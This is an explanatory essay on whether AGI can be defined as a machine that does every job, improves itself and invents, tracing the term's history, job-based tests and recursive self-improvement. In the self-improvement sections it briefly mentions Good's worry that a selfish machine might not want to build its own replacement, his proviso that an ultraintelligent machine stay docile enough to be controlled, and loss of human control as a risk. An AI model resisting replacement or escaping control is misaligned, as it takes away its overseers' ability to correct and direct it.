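# Can artificial general intelligence be defined as doing every job, improving itself and inventing?

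## What the term means and what a definition of it is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is better than any person at long division but can't do anything beyond arithmetic. Beyond this rough idea, researchers, companies and governments set quite different thresholds for AGI, and a machine can meet one of them while falling far short of another.

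One demanding proposal defines an AGI as a machine that can do all physical and cognitive jobs, improve itself, and invent. It would have to be able to replace plumbers as well as tax lawyers, do the research and engineering that produces a more capable AI system, and come up with new things, whereas most software reworks what people already know. Each condition is familiar on its own. *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that, among much else, "autonomously invent new science and technology". Whether the three conditions together can serve as a definition depends partly on what people have meant by the term, and probably more on what they want a definition for.

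### One term, coined twice

Something like all three conditions appeared as research aims before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to spend a summer on making machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, wanted to know how a machine could show originality on problems that nobody in a culture has solved, where every reasonable move has already failed and the solver needs a hunch. The proposers did not present these aims as criteria a machine must meet to earn a label, and they put self-improvement forward as a guess about what a truly intelligent machine would "probably" do. Physical work was also part of the early ambition. Minsky predicted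 in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). In it, Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. By advanced AI he meant systems that are at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain, can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise take a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could replace a person in work such as running a mine, flying an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a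 battle.

That is close to the jobs condition of the three-part definition, except that Gubrud wrote of replacing human brains and left physical work to automated factories and weapons. He also thought AI systems would likely be able to improve themselves once they reached human level, but he treated this as a consequence of AGI, not as part of its definition.

Gubrud's wording had little to do with the term's later spread. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general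 intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates the coinage to the mid-20th century. The aim is that old, but Goertzel, who asked his readers for earlier uses of the phrase, knew of none before Gubrud's. Goertzel never loved the term. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalls that it lacked "pizazz", and elsewhere he concedes that no real system will ever be totally general.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used the term rather differently, to mean, "loosely speaking", systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. This definition includes neither jobs nor a comparison with humans. The editors disliked the phrase "human-level intelligence" because people are so much better at some tasks than at others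 that the "level" is hard to state for a machine designed differently. They contrasted these systems with narrow AI, meaning programs that play chess or diagnose diseases. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had made their colleagues lose sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else in the field.

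Within about ten years, "artificial general intelligence" had acquired two meanings, a substitute for human labour and a capacity to learn. Both are still in use.

The labour sense of AGI then narrowed. Mitchell says common definitions lost their connection with the physical world as computers improved quickly at calculation while robots struggled with doorknobs and laundry. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing to most of the "economically valuable" tasks at a computer, a phrase that echoes OpenAI's 2018 charter. By 2025, a typical working definition required AI to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a project lasts for months. That definition comes from *AGI* (2025), a briefing by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.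 The definitions narrowed because robotics lagged, not because anyone had discovered that greasing a car takes no intelligence. The three-part definition returns to the older, wider sense by including physical jobs.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who says many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, readers who defined AGI differently could agree about everything the new model did and still disagree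 about the claim.

### Turning a definition into a test

To *operationalise* a definition is to turn it into a test whose result competent judges would agree on. "Has abilities about as broad as a person's" is not such a test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists four candidates that come closer, apparently in order of increasing difficulty. The first requires a program to fool half the judges into thinking it is human during a thirty-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures. The second requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee. The third requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the classes and get the degree. The fourth, the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, requires machines to be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. The article tentatively chooses this last test.

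Each of these settles questions that the bare definition leaves open. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The phrase also leaves open how much of the range of tasks a machine must cover and whether a single system must do it all.

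Whether a machine is as good as a human at a task can depend solely on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a machine fills in 100 tax returns and gets 80 right. Adults picked at random, each given the same instructions and a free afternoon, average 55, while working accountants average 92. The machine is better than the random adults but worse than the accountants, and a firm that replaced its accountants with the machine would send out two and a half times as many faulty returns.

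Real definitions differ in just this way:

| Definition | Which tasks | Compared with whom | How much of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | "The human brain", whose is not specified | "Essentially any phase" |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Complex problems, including ones unknown when the system was built | Nobody | "A variety" |
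| *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by 33 researchers | Cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | The adult's versatility and proficiency |
| METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Experts | The vast majority |
| Three-part definition | Physical and cognitive jobs, plus self-improvement and invention | Not stated; presumably whoever holds each job | All |

The last row requires doing all jobs, which no human being can do. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations, but allows that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep might train itself for all of them. The jobs condition therefore compares the machine with the whole workforce, each worker in their own occupation. That is a much higher bar than "about as broad as a person", and anyone who accepts the three-part definition has to accept that no person would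 satisfy it.

Another problem with "all" is that a single occupation a machine can't do can keep it from passing the test indefinitely, even if it can do every other one. That machine would pass a test that requires "most" occupations, but such a test needs a list of occupations and a way of counting, because most occupations, most hours of work and most wages are different quantities.

A definition seldom specifies whether the machine may use other software, whether a person may check its work, or how much it may cost to run. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was solving coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). It cost about $30 a puzzle in an economical mode and as much as $3,000 in another, according to figures that François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, gave Science News. Those are different results if the definition requires the machine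 to do the work for what a person would charge.

MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by stitching together the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which MIRI concedes is also true of people. It would still not count as general, because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another or handle problems that none of its parts was built for. But a large enough collection of specialist programs might pass a test that only checks whether some machine can do each job, so anyone who wants AGI to mean a single machine has to include that requirement in the test.

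The main exercise in Aguilera Briones shows how much these choices matter. It tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficiency of learning, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without data on whether the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might reach different results on some details, but the overall split between definitions would be hard to dispute.

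### The warning from chess

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Chess had fixed rules, undisputed results and a well-defined comparison group in the grandmasters, and it was also prestigious. In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, Claude Shannon listed it with proving theorems and writing music among "the most advanced human thought activities". Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. MIRI, which quotes Newell and Good, points out that by 2013 machines had been better than the best human players for about 15 years, yet AGI still appeared to be decades away.

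The mistake was to assume that a machine good at chess would be good at everything else. People become grandmasters through memory, planning and years of study, which are useful for other things too, so in people chess skill is decent evidence of a capable mind. Deep Blue reached that level largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, so its skill was much weaker evidence of other abilities. Newell and colleagues had considered that there might be a "trick" to chess that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, but they saw no sign of one.

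A definition that requires a machine to do every job gives less protection against a trick of this kind than it seems to. No trick works for every job, but nobody can test a machine on every job either. Any practical test will use a sample, and someone will then have to argue from the sample to the rest, which is the step where the chess argument failed. Musser notes that with each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, the field used to redraw the boundary to keep machines on the far side of it. People who discard every test once a machine has passed it also fail to learn from chess. It is more honest to say beforehand what a pass would show.

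### What a definition is for

How good a definition is depends on what it is for. Aguilera Briones borrows a method from philosophy, which is to ask what a concept would have to be like to serve its purpose rather than what it really means. A definition of AGI has at least four uses, and they place conflicting demands on it.

Settling a claim requires a result that the losing side will accept. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a financial definition, $100 billion in profits, which METR lists among the definitions based on economic effects. It is one of the best definitions for settling claims because an auditor could apply it. But profits are almost no guide to what the machine can do, since a company might earn the money with a narrow product. The three-part definition settles claims in one direction only. If a machine met all three conditions, few people would deny that it was AGI,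 but many would still use the term for machines that met only one or two.

Forecasters need wording that every respondent reads the same way, because small changes in wording can move the predicted dates by decades. In a survey of experts cited by Aguilera Briones, the median date for unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Developments in AI since the survey have made these dates stale, but the 69-year gap between two similar descriptions is still instructive, because "can do all jobs" could be a paraphrase of either.

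Researchers can coordinate around a much looser definition than a law needs. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted one that would give "maximally useful guidance to practical AI work", and their emphasis on learning to solve unfamiliar problems told people what to build. "Able to do all jobs" describes a goal but gives an engineer little idea of what to try next. Yet Goertzel and Pennachin's description is too loose for a statute, because a court must decide whether a given system is covered. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has worked on AGI for decades, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". It also matters who writes the legal definition. Aguilera Briones argues that a threshold proposed by a company that profits from it isn't wrong for that reason, but is less fit to be a public standard, just as people distrust a safety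 rule drafted by the firm it governs.

The conflict is sharpest over safeguards. A definition used to trigger precautions has to be met early, while there is time to act, and some false alarms are tolerable. The three-part definition is badly suited to this because it requires all three conditions, so it would not trigger precautions until the last one was met. A machine that could run an AI laboratory's research unaided but could not lay bricks would not be AGI under the definition, yet it might well be the machine that a regulator most needed to know about. METR warns that the dangers it associates with AGI, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, could appear to a lesser degree in systems that fall short of the threshold.

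## The view that AGI is a machine that can do people's jobs

A job test is any test of whether a machine is AGI based on the paid human work it can do. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* says the key question about AI is now "can it hold down a job" rather than "can it think". People who disagree about what intelligence is can usually agree on whether the accounts are right or the roof still leaks. Whether a machine can do a paralegal's work also matters a great deal to law firms and paralegals, while no one's livelihood depends on whether it has general intelligence in the abstract.

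Testing whether a machine can do people's jobs doesn't require a theory of how minds work. An employer can judge a machine by its work, as they would new staff, without first settling how memory is organised or what it is to understand a contract. Jobs are also harder to fake than most tests researchers have used. A program might get through a thirty-minute conversation by being evasive, but a receptionist has to deal with lost visitors, broken lifts and impatient couriers for months, and it is hard to think of one trick that would work for all of these. Testers still have to infer from a sample of jobs how well a machine would do the rest, but each job in the sample involves many kinds of task.

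### From the employment test to the remote worker

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints, he required AI programs to be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His 22 examples included financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counsellor. They came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs called America's Job Bank, according to his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of them, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

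Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 MIRI article that tentatively adopts Nilsson's test, suggested carrying it out by fixing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. This would make the result much easier to check. But exams written for people leave out abilities that candidates are assumed to have. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a traffic cone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when the test taker is a machine, because they assume the basic features of human intelligence.

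The best-known version of this view is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which says that AGI means systems that are "highly autonomous" and that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter does not explain how to measure "most", and the company has not kept to one definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. The principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

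A more demanding version is "high-level machine intelligence", which surveys of AI researchers define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones discusses a more exact forecasting threshold, which requires machines to be capable of filling more than 90%, rather than all, of the economic roles of 2025.

A more recent version of this view describes an AI colleague instead of listing jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined a "drop-in remote worker", and *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) turned this idea into a forecasting question. The worker would be an AI agent that a company could bring in "like a new human hire". It would message colleagues, use the company's software and work alone on a project for weeks. The question *in what year will we have agi*, on the forecasting site Manifold, uses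 the same standard but excludes machines that are both slower and more expensive than a person. For a machine that is cheaper but slower, the question's author has not yet set an exact threshold and requires only that using it "commonly make sense".

| Version | Which work | What share | What standard | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | All kinds of paid jobs | All, with progress as a fraction | Acceptable work | Not stated |
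| MIRI, 2013 | A fixed list of economically important jobs | The whole list, or nearly | A pass in each job's exam | No |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | Most | Better than humans | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Tasks that human workers do | Every task | Better than human workers, unaided | Yes, the machine must be cheaper |
| The 2025 threshold | Economic roles of 2025 | More than 90% | Able to fill the role | Not stated |
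| Drop-in remote worker | Work through a computer | No share given | Like a new colleague, for weeks at a time | Yes, in the Manifold question |

The versions cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. A machine exactly as good as human workers at every job would pass Nilsson's test but not the Charter's, because it would not outperform anyone. The reverse is true of a machine that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work but was very bad at the rest. Small changes of wording also affect which machines qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, presents its definition as similar to the Charter's but requires only work "at or above human level", which a machine that merely equalled human workers would satisfy.

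The share of jobs a machine can do also depends on how the jobs are weighted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a threshold from Benjamin Mann of Anthropic, who would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once machines could pass a test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 are cleaners and carers earning $20,000 a year and 40 are programmers and lawyers earning $100,000. A machine that can do only the programmers' and lawyers' work covers 77% of the wages but 40% of the workers, so it would meet the 50% threshold only if jobs are weighted by pay.

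### Capability and adoption

Anyone who defines AGI this way has to decide whether machines must actually have taken over the work or only be able to do it. In his 2005 article, Nilsson first made performing people's jobs the test, then proposed to "finesse" whether those jobs had actually been automated and to test only "the capability to automate them". He reasoned, as MIRI records in a footnote, that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did".

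Neither the number of jobs that people no longer do nor the number that machines now do measures what machines can do. When cars replaced horse-drawn buggies, most whip makers lost their trade, though no machine could do their work. The first count would wrongly include whip making among the jobs machines can do. The second would leave it out even if a machine could make whips, because hardly anyone wants them now.

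Employment figures can also mislead in the other direction. People may keep jobs that a machine could do because the law requires a human signature, customers prefer a person, or the machine costs too much. Ren and Khoja allow for this in their forecasting questions. One is about a company worth $100 billion that AIs run entirely. The company still counts if it employs people for legal reasons or as figureheads. Another is about a house that robots build without help, which has to meet professional standards like California's but doesn't need a permit.

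Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the distinction simply. The share of tasks that machines could do is a ceiling, and the share they actually do rises towards it, slowed by cost and the difficulty of reorganising work. Song sets the ceiling at 1 − e^(−βA), where A is the machines' capability and β is a constant that determines how quickly the ceiling rises with capability. With β equal to 1, machines could do 90% of tasks when capability reaches about 2.3 and 99% when it reaches about 4.6, but no finite level of capability would let them do all tasks. Song chose this curve for convenience and did not fit it to data. If the last tasks are anything like that hard, though, a definition of AGI that requires machines to do every job would be met much later than one that requires nearly every job.

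Definitions based on economic effects measure adoption. METR lists one that dates AGI to when the world economy grows by 10% a year, which might not happen until years after machines can do the work. Confusing adoption with capability also affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say that "full automation of labor", which surveyed experts expect decades later than high-level machine intelligence, requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked about feasibility, so deployment should not explain the gap between the two dates. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post, advises people who ask forecasting questions to say whether they mean when something happens or when it becomes feasible.

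AGI is better defined by capability than by adoption, but capability is harder to observe. Somebody has to demonstrate it. An unreleased machine would count under the Manifold question, but the question's author plans to err on the side of disbelieving company leaders who say they have one. Adoption is useful as evidence of capability. A firm that has relied on a machine's work for two years, at its own risk, has tested it more thoroughly than an exam could. If no firm has done so, that is much weaker evidence that the machine can't do the work, since firms have many other reasons to keep people on.

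### A list of jobs that keeps changing

A definition of AGI that refers to "jobs" has to specify which year's jobs count. If the list is always the current one, then as machines take over work, people move into jobs that machines can't do yet, and those jobs fill the list. Machines could then do more every year and never be able to do "most" of the work that people do for pay.

The obvious remedy is to freeze the list, as the 2025 threshold does. Ren and Khoja do this for one kind of work, asking whether an AI will be capable of more than 99% of the computer-aided design labour done in 2025. Evaluators could give the machine a detailed specification and compare its design with what a professional might have produced that year. This freezes the standard as well as the list, which matters because what professionals can produce changes as they use AI.

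A frozen list goes out of date, though. If the list had been frozen in 1800, when most people worked on the land, tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines would by now have gone a long way towards passing, yet nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. A list frozen in 2025 will eventually have the same fault, because it will include work that nobody wants done any more and leave out newer work. Nilsson's *The Future of Work*, an essay on automation and employment, argues that new jobs will often be open to automation too. That is plausible, but the 1800 list shows why a tester shouldn't assume it. It would be better to freeze the list for the main count and then try the machine on a few occupations that did not exist at the freeze, since its builders could not have prepared it for those.

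### Many narrow machines

The combine harvester suggests an objection that would hold even if the list of jobs never changed. Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, so a bigger version of MIRI's Kludge AI could pass his test with 1,500 programs, one for each title in America's Job Bank and each useless outside its own occupation.

A machine could quite realistically do a single job without having general intelligence. Muehlhauser admits that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived. But Google built one using what he calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in advance.

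Nilsson did not want the job test passed with special-purpose systems. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote him arguing instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But he was advising researchers on how to reach the goal, so the test itself still allows special-purpose systems. Adams and colleagues rule them out by requiring that the machine take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, would have needed a good deal of reprogramming to work in insurance, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

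Another reply is that many jobs are too varied for a narrow program. Foresight Institute notes that a housekeeping cleaner's job already includes making coffee in an unfamiliar house, which MIRI lists as a separate test of AGI. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) recalls a challenge he set in 1996 to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot had to work for a year without returning to the factory and learn tasks its programmers had not foreseen, so a program that could do only what its builders had planned for would fail at this one job.

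This reply works for errand-runners and probably less well for proofreaders. Whether 1,500 specialist programs amount to a general system depends on who builds the program for the 1,501st job. If the collection can build it by itself, the collection is a general system, however its parts are arranged. If human engineers have to build it, most of the generality is in the engineers. People who use the word AGI mainly to talk about wages may not care about this distinction, since 1,500 specialists would compete with as many workers as one generalist.

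### Human level or economy level

When colleagues found his test too hard, Nilsson replied that "humans do all of those things". Humanity as a whole does them, but no one person does them all. *A Definition of AGI* rejects comparing a machine with everybody at once. The forecasting question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* quotes the paper as defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and rejecting "a superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know.

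Muehlhauser answers that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of the vocational exams if they could spend a lifetime training for each skill. On this view, a person's generality lies in the jobs they could have learned. This is a fair defence of the job test as a sign of general intelligence, but it also implies that the test is meant to detect the ability to learn, which a machine might have long before it had trained for every occupation.

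### Whether paid work measures a mind

Pay depends on things outside the worker's mind, such as how many people offer the same skill, what the law permits and what customers want. A nanny has a job doing what a parent does at home unpaid. If a definition of AGI weights jobs by pay, a rise in carers' wages could move a machine from above the threshold to below it without any change in the machine. Aguilera Briones raises a related objection, that displacing workers is not the same as matching their cognition. Davis observes that new technology often transforms a whole process rather than repeating what people did. A dishwashing machine replaces much of a human dishwasher's labour without having any of that person's mental abilities.

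Someone who defends the job test can reply that it treats work as evidence of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Nilsson mostly wrote in this way. In his history of AI, he wrote that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do what people now do for pay. In the 2005 abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, he wrote that it implies that "most of the tasks" people perform for pay could be automated. Both statements make the ability to do jobs a necessary condition of human-level AI. The Charter goes further and makes outperforming people at work the whole definition. The objection about mental properties is therefore much stronger against the Charter than against Nilsson. A machine that can't do most jobs plainly lacks something people have, but one that can do them might be a collection of machines that each do a narrow task.

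Some critics think that matching people is the wrong goal. Nilsson reports the view of Pat Hayes and Ken Ford that AI need not imitate people any more than airplanes imitate birds, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answers that employers will always want something cheaper than human labour, and that scientists will go on building models of the brain in order to understand it. The employers' motive is close to what worries the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), who warns of a "Turing Trap" in which machines that replace workers, instead of making them more productive, concentrate wealth and power until those without power have no way to improve their position. His warning is a reason to be wary of aiming at AGI in the Charter's sense, but it does not make the Charter's definition a less accurate description of what OpenAI set out to build.

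## The view that AGI is a machine that can improve itself

Building AI systems differs from the other jobs a machine might take over, because a machine that could do it as well as today's researchers could work on its own weaknesses, including its inability to do those other jobs. Some people therefore treat self-improvement as the mark of AGI.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces this view to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The full argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good.

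### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
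5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step needs support, because a machine that designs better than people do can't necessarily design something better than itself. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. The fourth step also requires that improvements not become too hard to find. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, all the later gains together would never exceed the first.

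Good's conclusion was conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage often omit this condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good defined his machine by its intellectual superiority and derived self-improvement as a consequence. In an earlier version, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he required only that the machine be "good enough" to design a better one. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and would no longer need to work. That passage contains all three conditions of the three-part definition, but in it the machines take over invention and work because they improve themselves.

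### From consequence to criterion

Later writers gradually put more emphasis on self-improvement. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's definition in full and still considers superhuman intelligence essential. But Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Good as proposing that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter". This standard is much lower than Good's, because a machine might meet it while being worse than people at law or poetry. The summary identifies the machine by its ability to improve itself, although it describes an argument about risk and isn't meant as a definition of AGI.

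*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes self-improvement an explicit requirement. The scale runs from fixed office automation to "full artificial general intelligence" and beyond. It scores a system on ten axes, including self-revision, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole score zero. To reach the higher levels, a system must also gain a minimum amount of capability per unit of resources that it commits on its own initiative. Chojecki proves that, under certain conditions, a system one level below full AGI that improves fast enough will eventually become superintelligent. This is close to Good's argument, except that self-improvement is now part of what qualifies a machine as AGI.

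### Four things called self-improvement

Whether this is a sensible requirement depends on what counts as self-improvement, and people use the phrase for at least four things.

The mildest form of self-improvement is learning from use. A spam filter does this whenever someone marks a message as junk, and an office assistant program does it when it records how its user likes reports laid out. Such a system gains information, but the way it learns stays the same.

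A system can also tune its own scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and helper agents. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the OpenAI model running fleets of helper agents, adjusting them individually, and starting and stopping them in waves. A better scaffold can make a system much more useful, but the underlying model stays the same, which probably limits how far such improvement can go.

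Next, a system can do part of AI research under direction. OpenAI calls this an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built one. Such a system can do this research without improving itself. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the model had five hours and one graphics processor to raise the scores of small open-source models made by other organisations.

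Finally, a system can run the whole cycle. It decides what to try, builds and trains a new system, tests it, and hands it the work. The new system then repeats the cycle. If people do none of the essential work, this is recursive self-improvement, the process Good's argument describes.

The boundary between directed research and the whole cycle is blurred. Chojecki divides a revision into proposing a change, implementing it and validating it, and scores how much of each stage the machine did by itself. If the three stages have equal weight, a machine that thinks of a change unprompted, writes 90% of the code and automates half of the checks scores 0.8. A machine that does all the coding and checking for a person's idea scores about 0.67. The scores are close, even though the second machine still depends on people for ideas.

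The word "itself" is ambiguous, because when a laboratory uses one model to build the next, the old model does not change. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". He also thought that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or many. Excluding successors from the definition would be odd, because a machine could then do all the work of an AI laboratory without counting as self-improving.

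### The case for the criterion

The best argument for requiring the whole cycle is that it marks the point at which human effort stops limiting progress in AI. A laboratory with 500 researchers has to find and train 500 more people to double its research staff. If machines do the research, the laboratory can run more copies of them, although chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would still limit progress. By contrast, nothing in particular happens when a machine crosses a threshold like "most economically valuable work" by going from 50% of the work to 51%.

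Self-improvement is also a narrower target than doing every job, since a tester would need to examine the work of one kind of laboratory rather than 1,500 occupations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess and likely to suit the current strengths of AI systems. If AI research does suit these systems unusually well, they may master it long before they can do most other things, which would make self-improvement a poor sign of generality.

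Another argument for this definition is based on risk. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could speed up AI progress until the other dangers in its policy, such as new biological weapons, "develop very quickly". Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Yet they define AGI by economically valuable work, and the two positions are compatible. Risk is a very good reason to watch for automated AI research, but a regulator can do that without calling it AGI.

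### Company goals and thresholds

The companies mostly treat self-improvement as a goal or a danger sign. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working "under human supervision", by March 2028. The Information describes AI that can do research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. But people at OpenAI don't seem to think AGI requires self-improvement. According to Latent.Space, when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted. Both could be right only if a machine can be AGI while people still direct its research.

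The safety frameworks are more exact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement, and the company confirmed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it would keep using the earlier document. Anthropic's policy has one threshold, which a model can meet in either of two ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has critical capability levels for machine-learning research and development (ML R&D).

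| Company | Threshold | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", defined as either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months |
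| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", with costs "within a factor of 5", or "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for ML R&D | Set to identify when such capabilities may, "if not properly managed, reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" |

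OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a description of what the machine can do with a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic's measure is "double the rate of progress", meaning as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would produce two years' gains in one, or about 81-fold. Anthropic explained on its policy page in April 2026 that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

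These measures of speed are more useful as warnings than as definitions. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up. With good enough tools, either company could also reach its threshold while people still chose every experiment, so the machines would have sped up research without running the cycle themselves.

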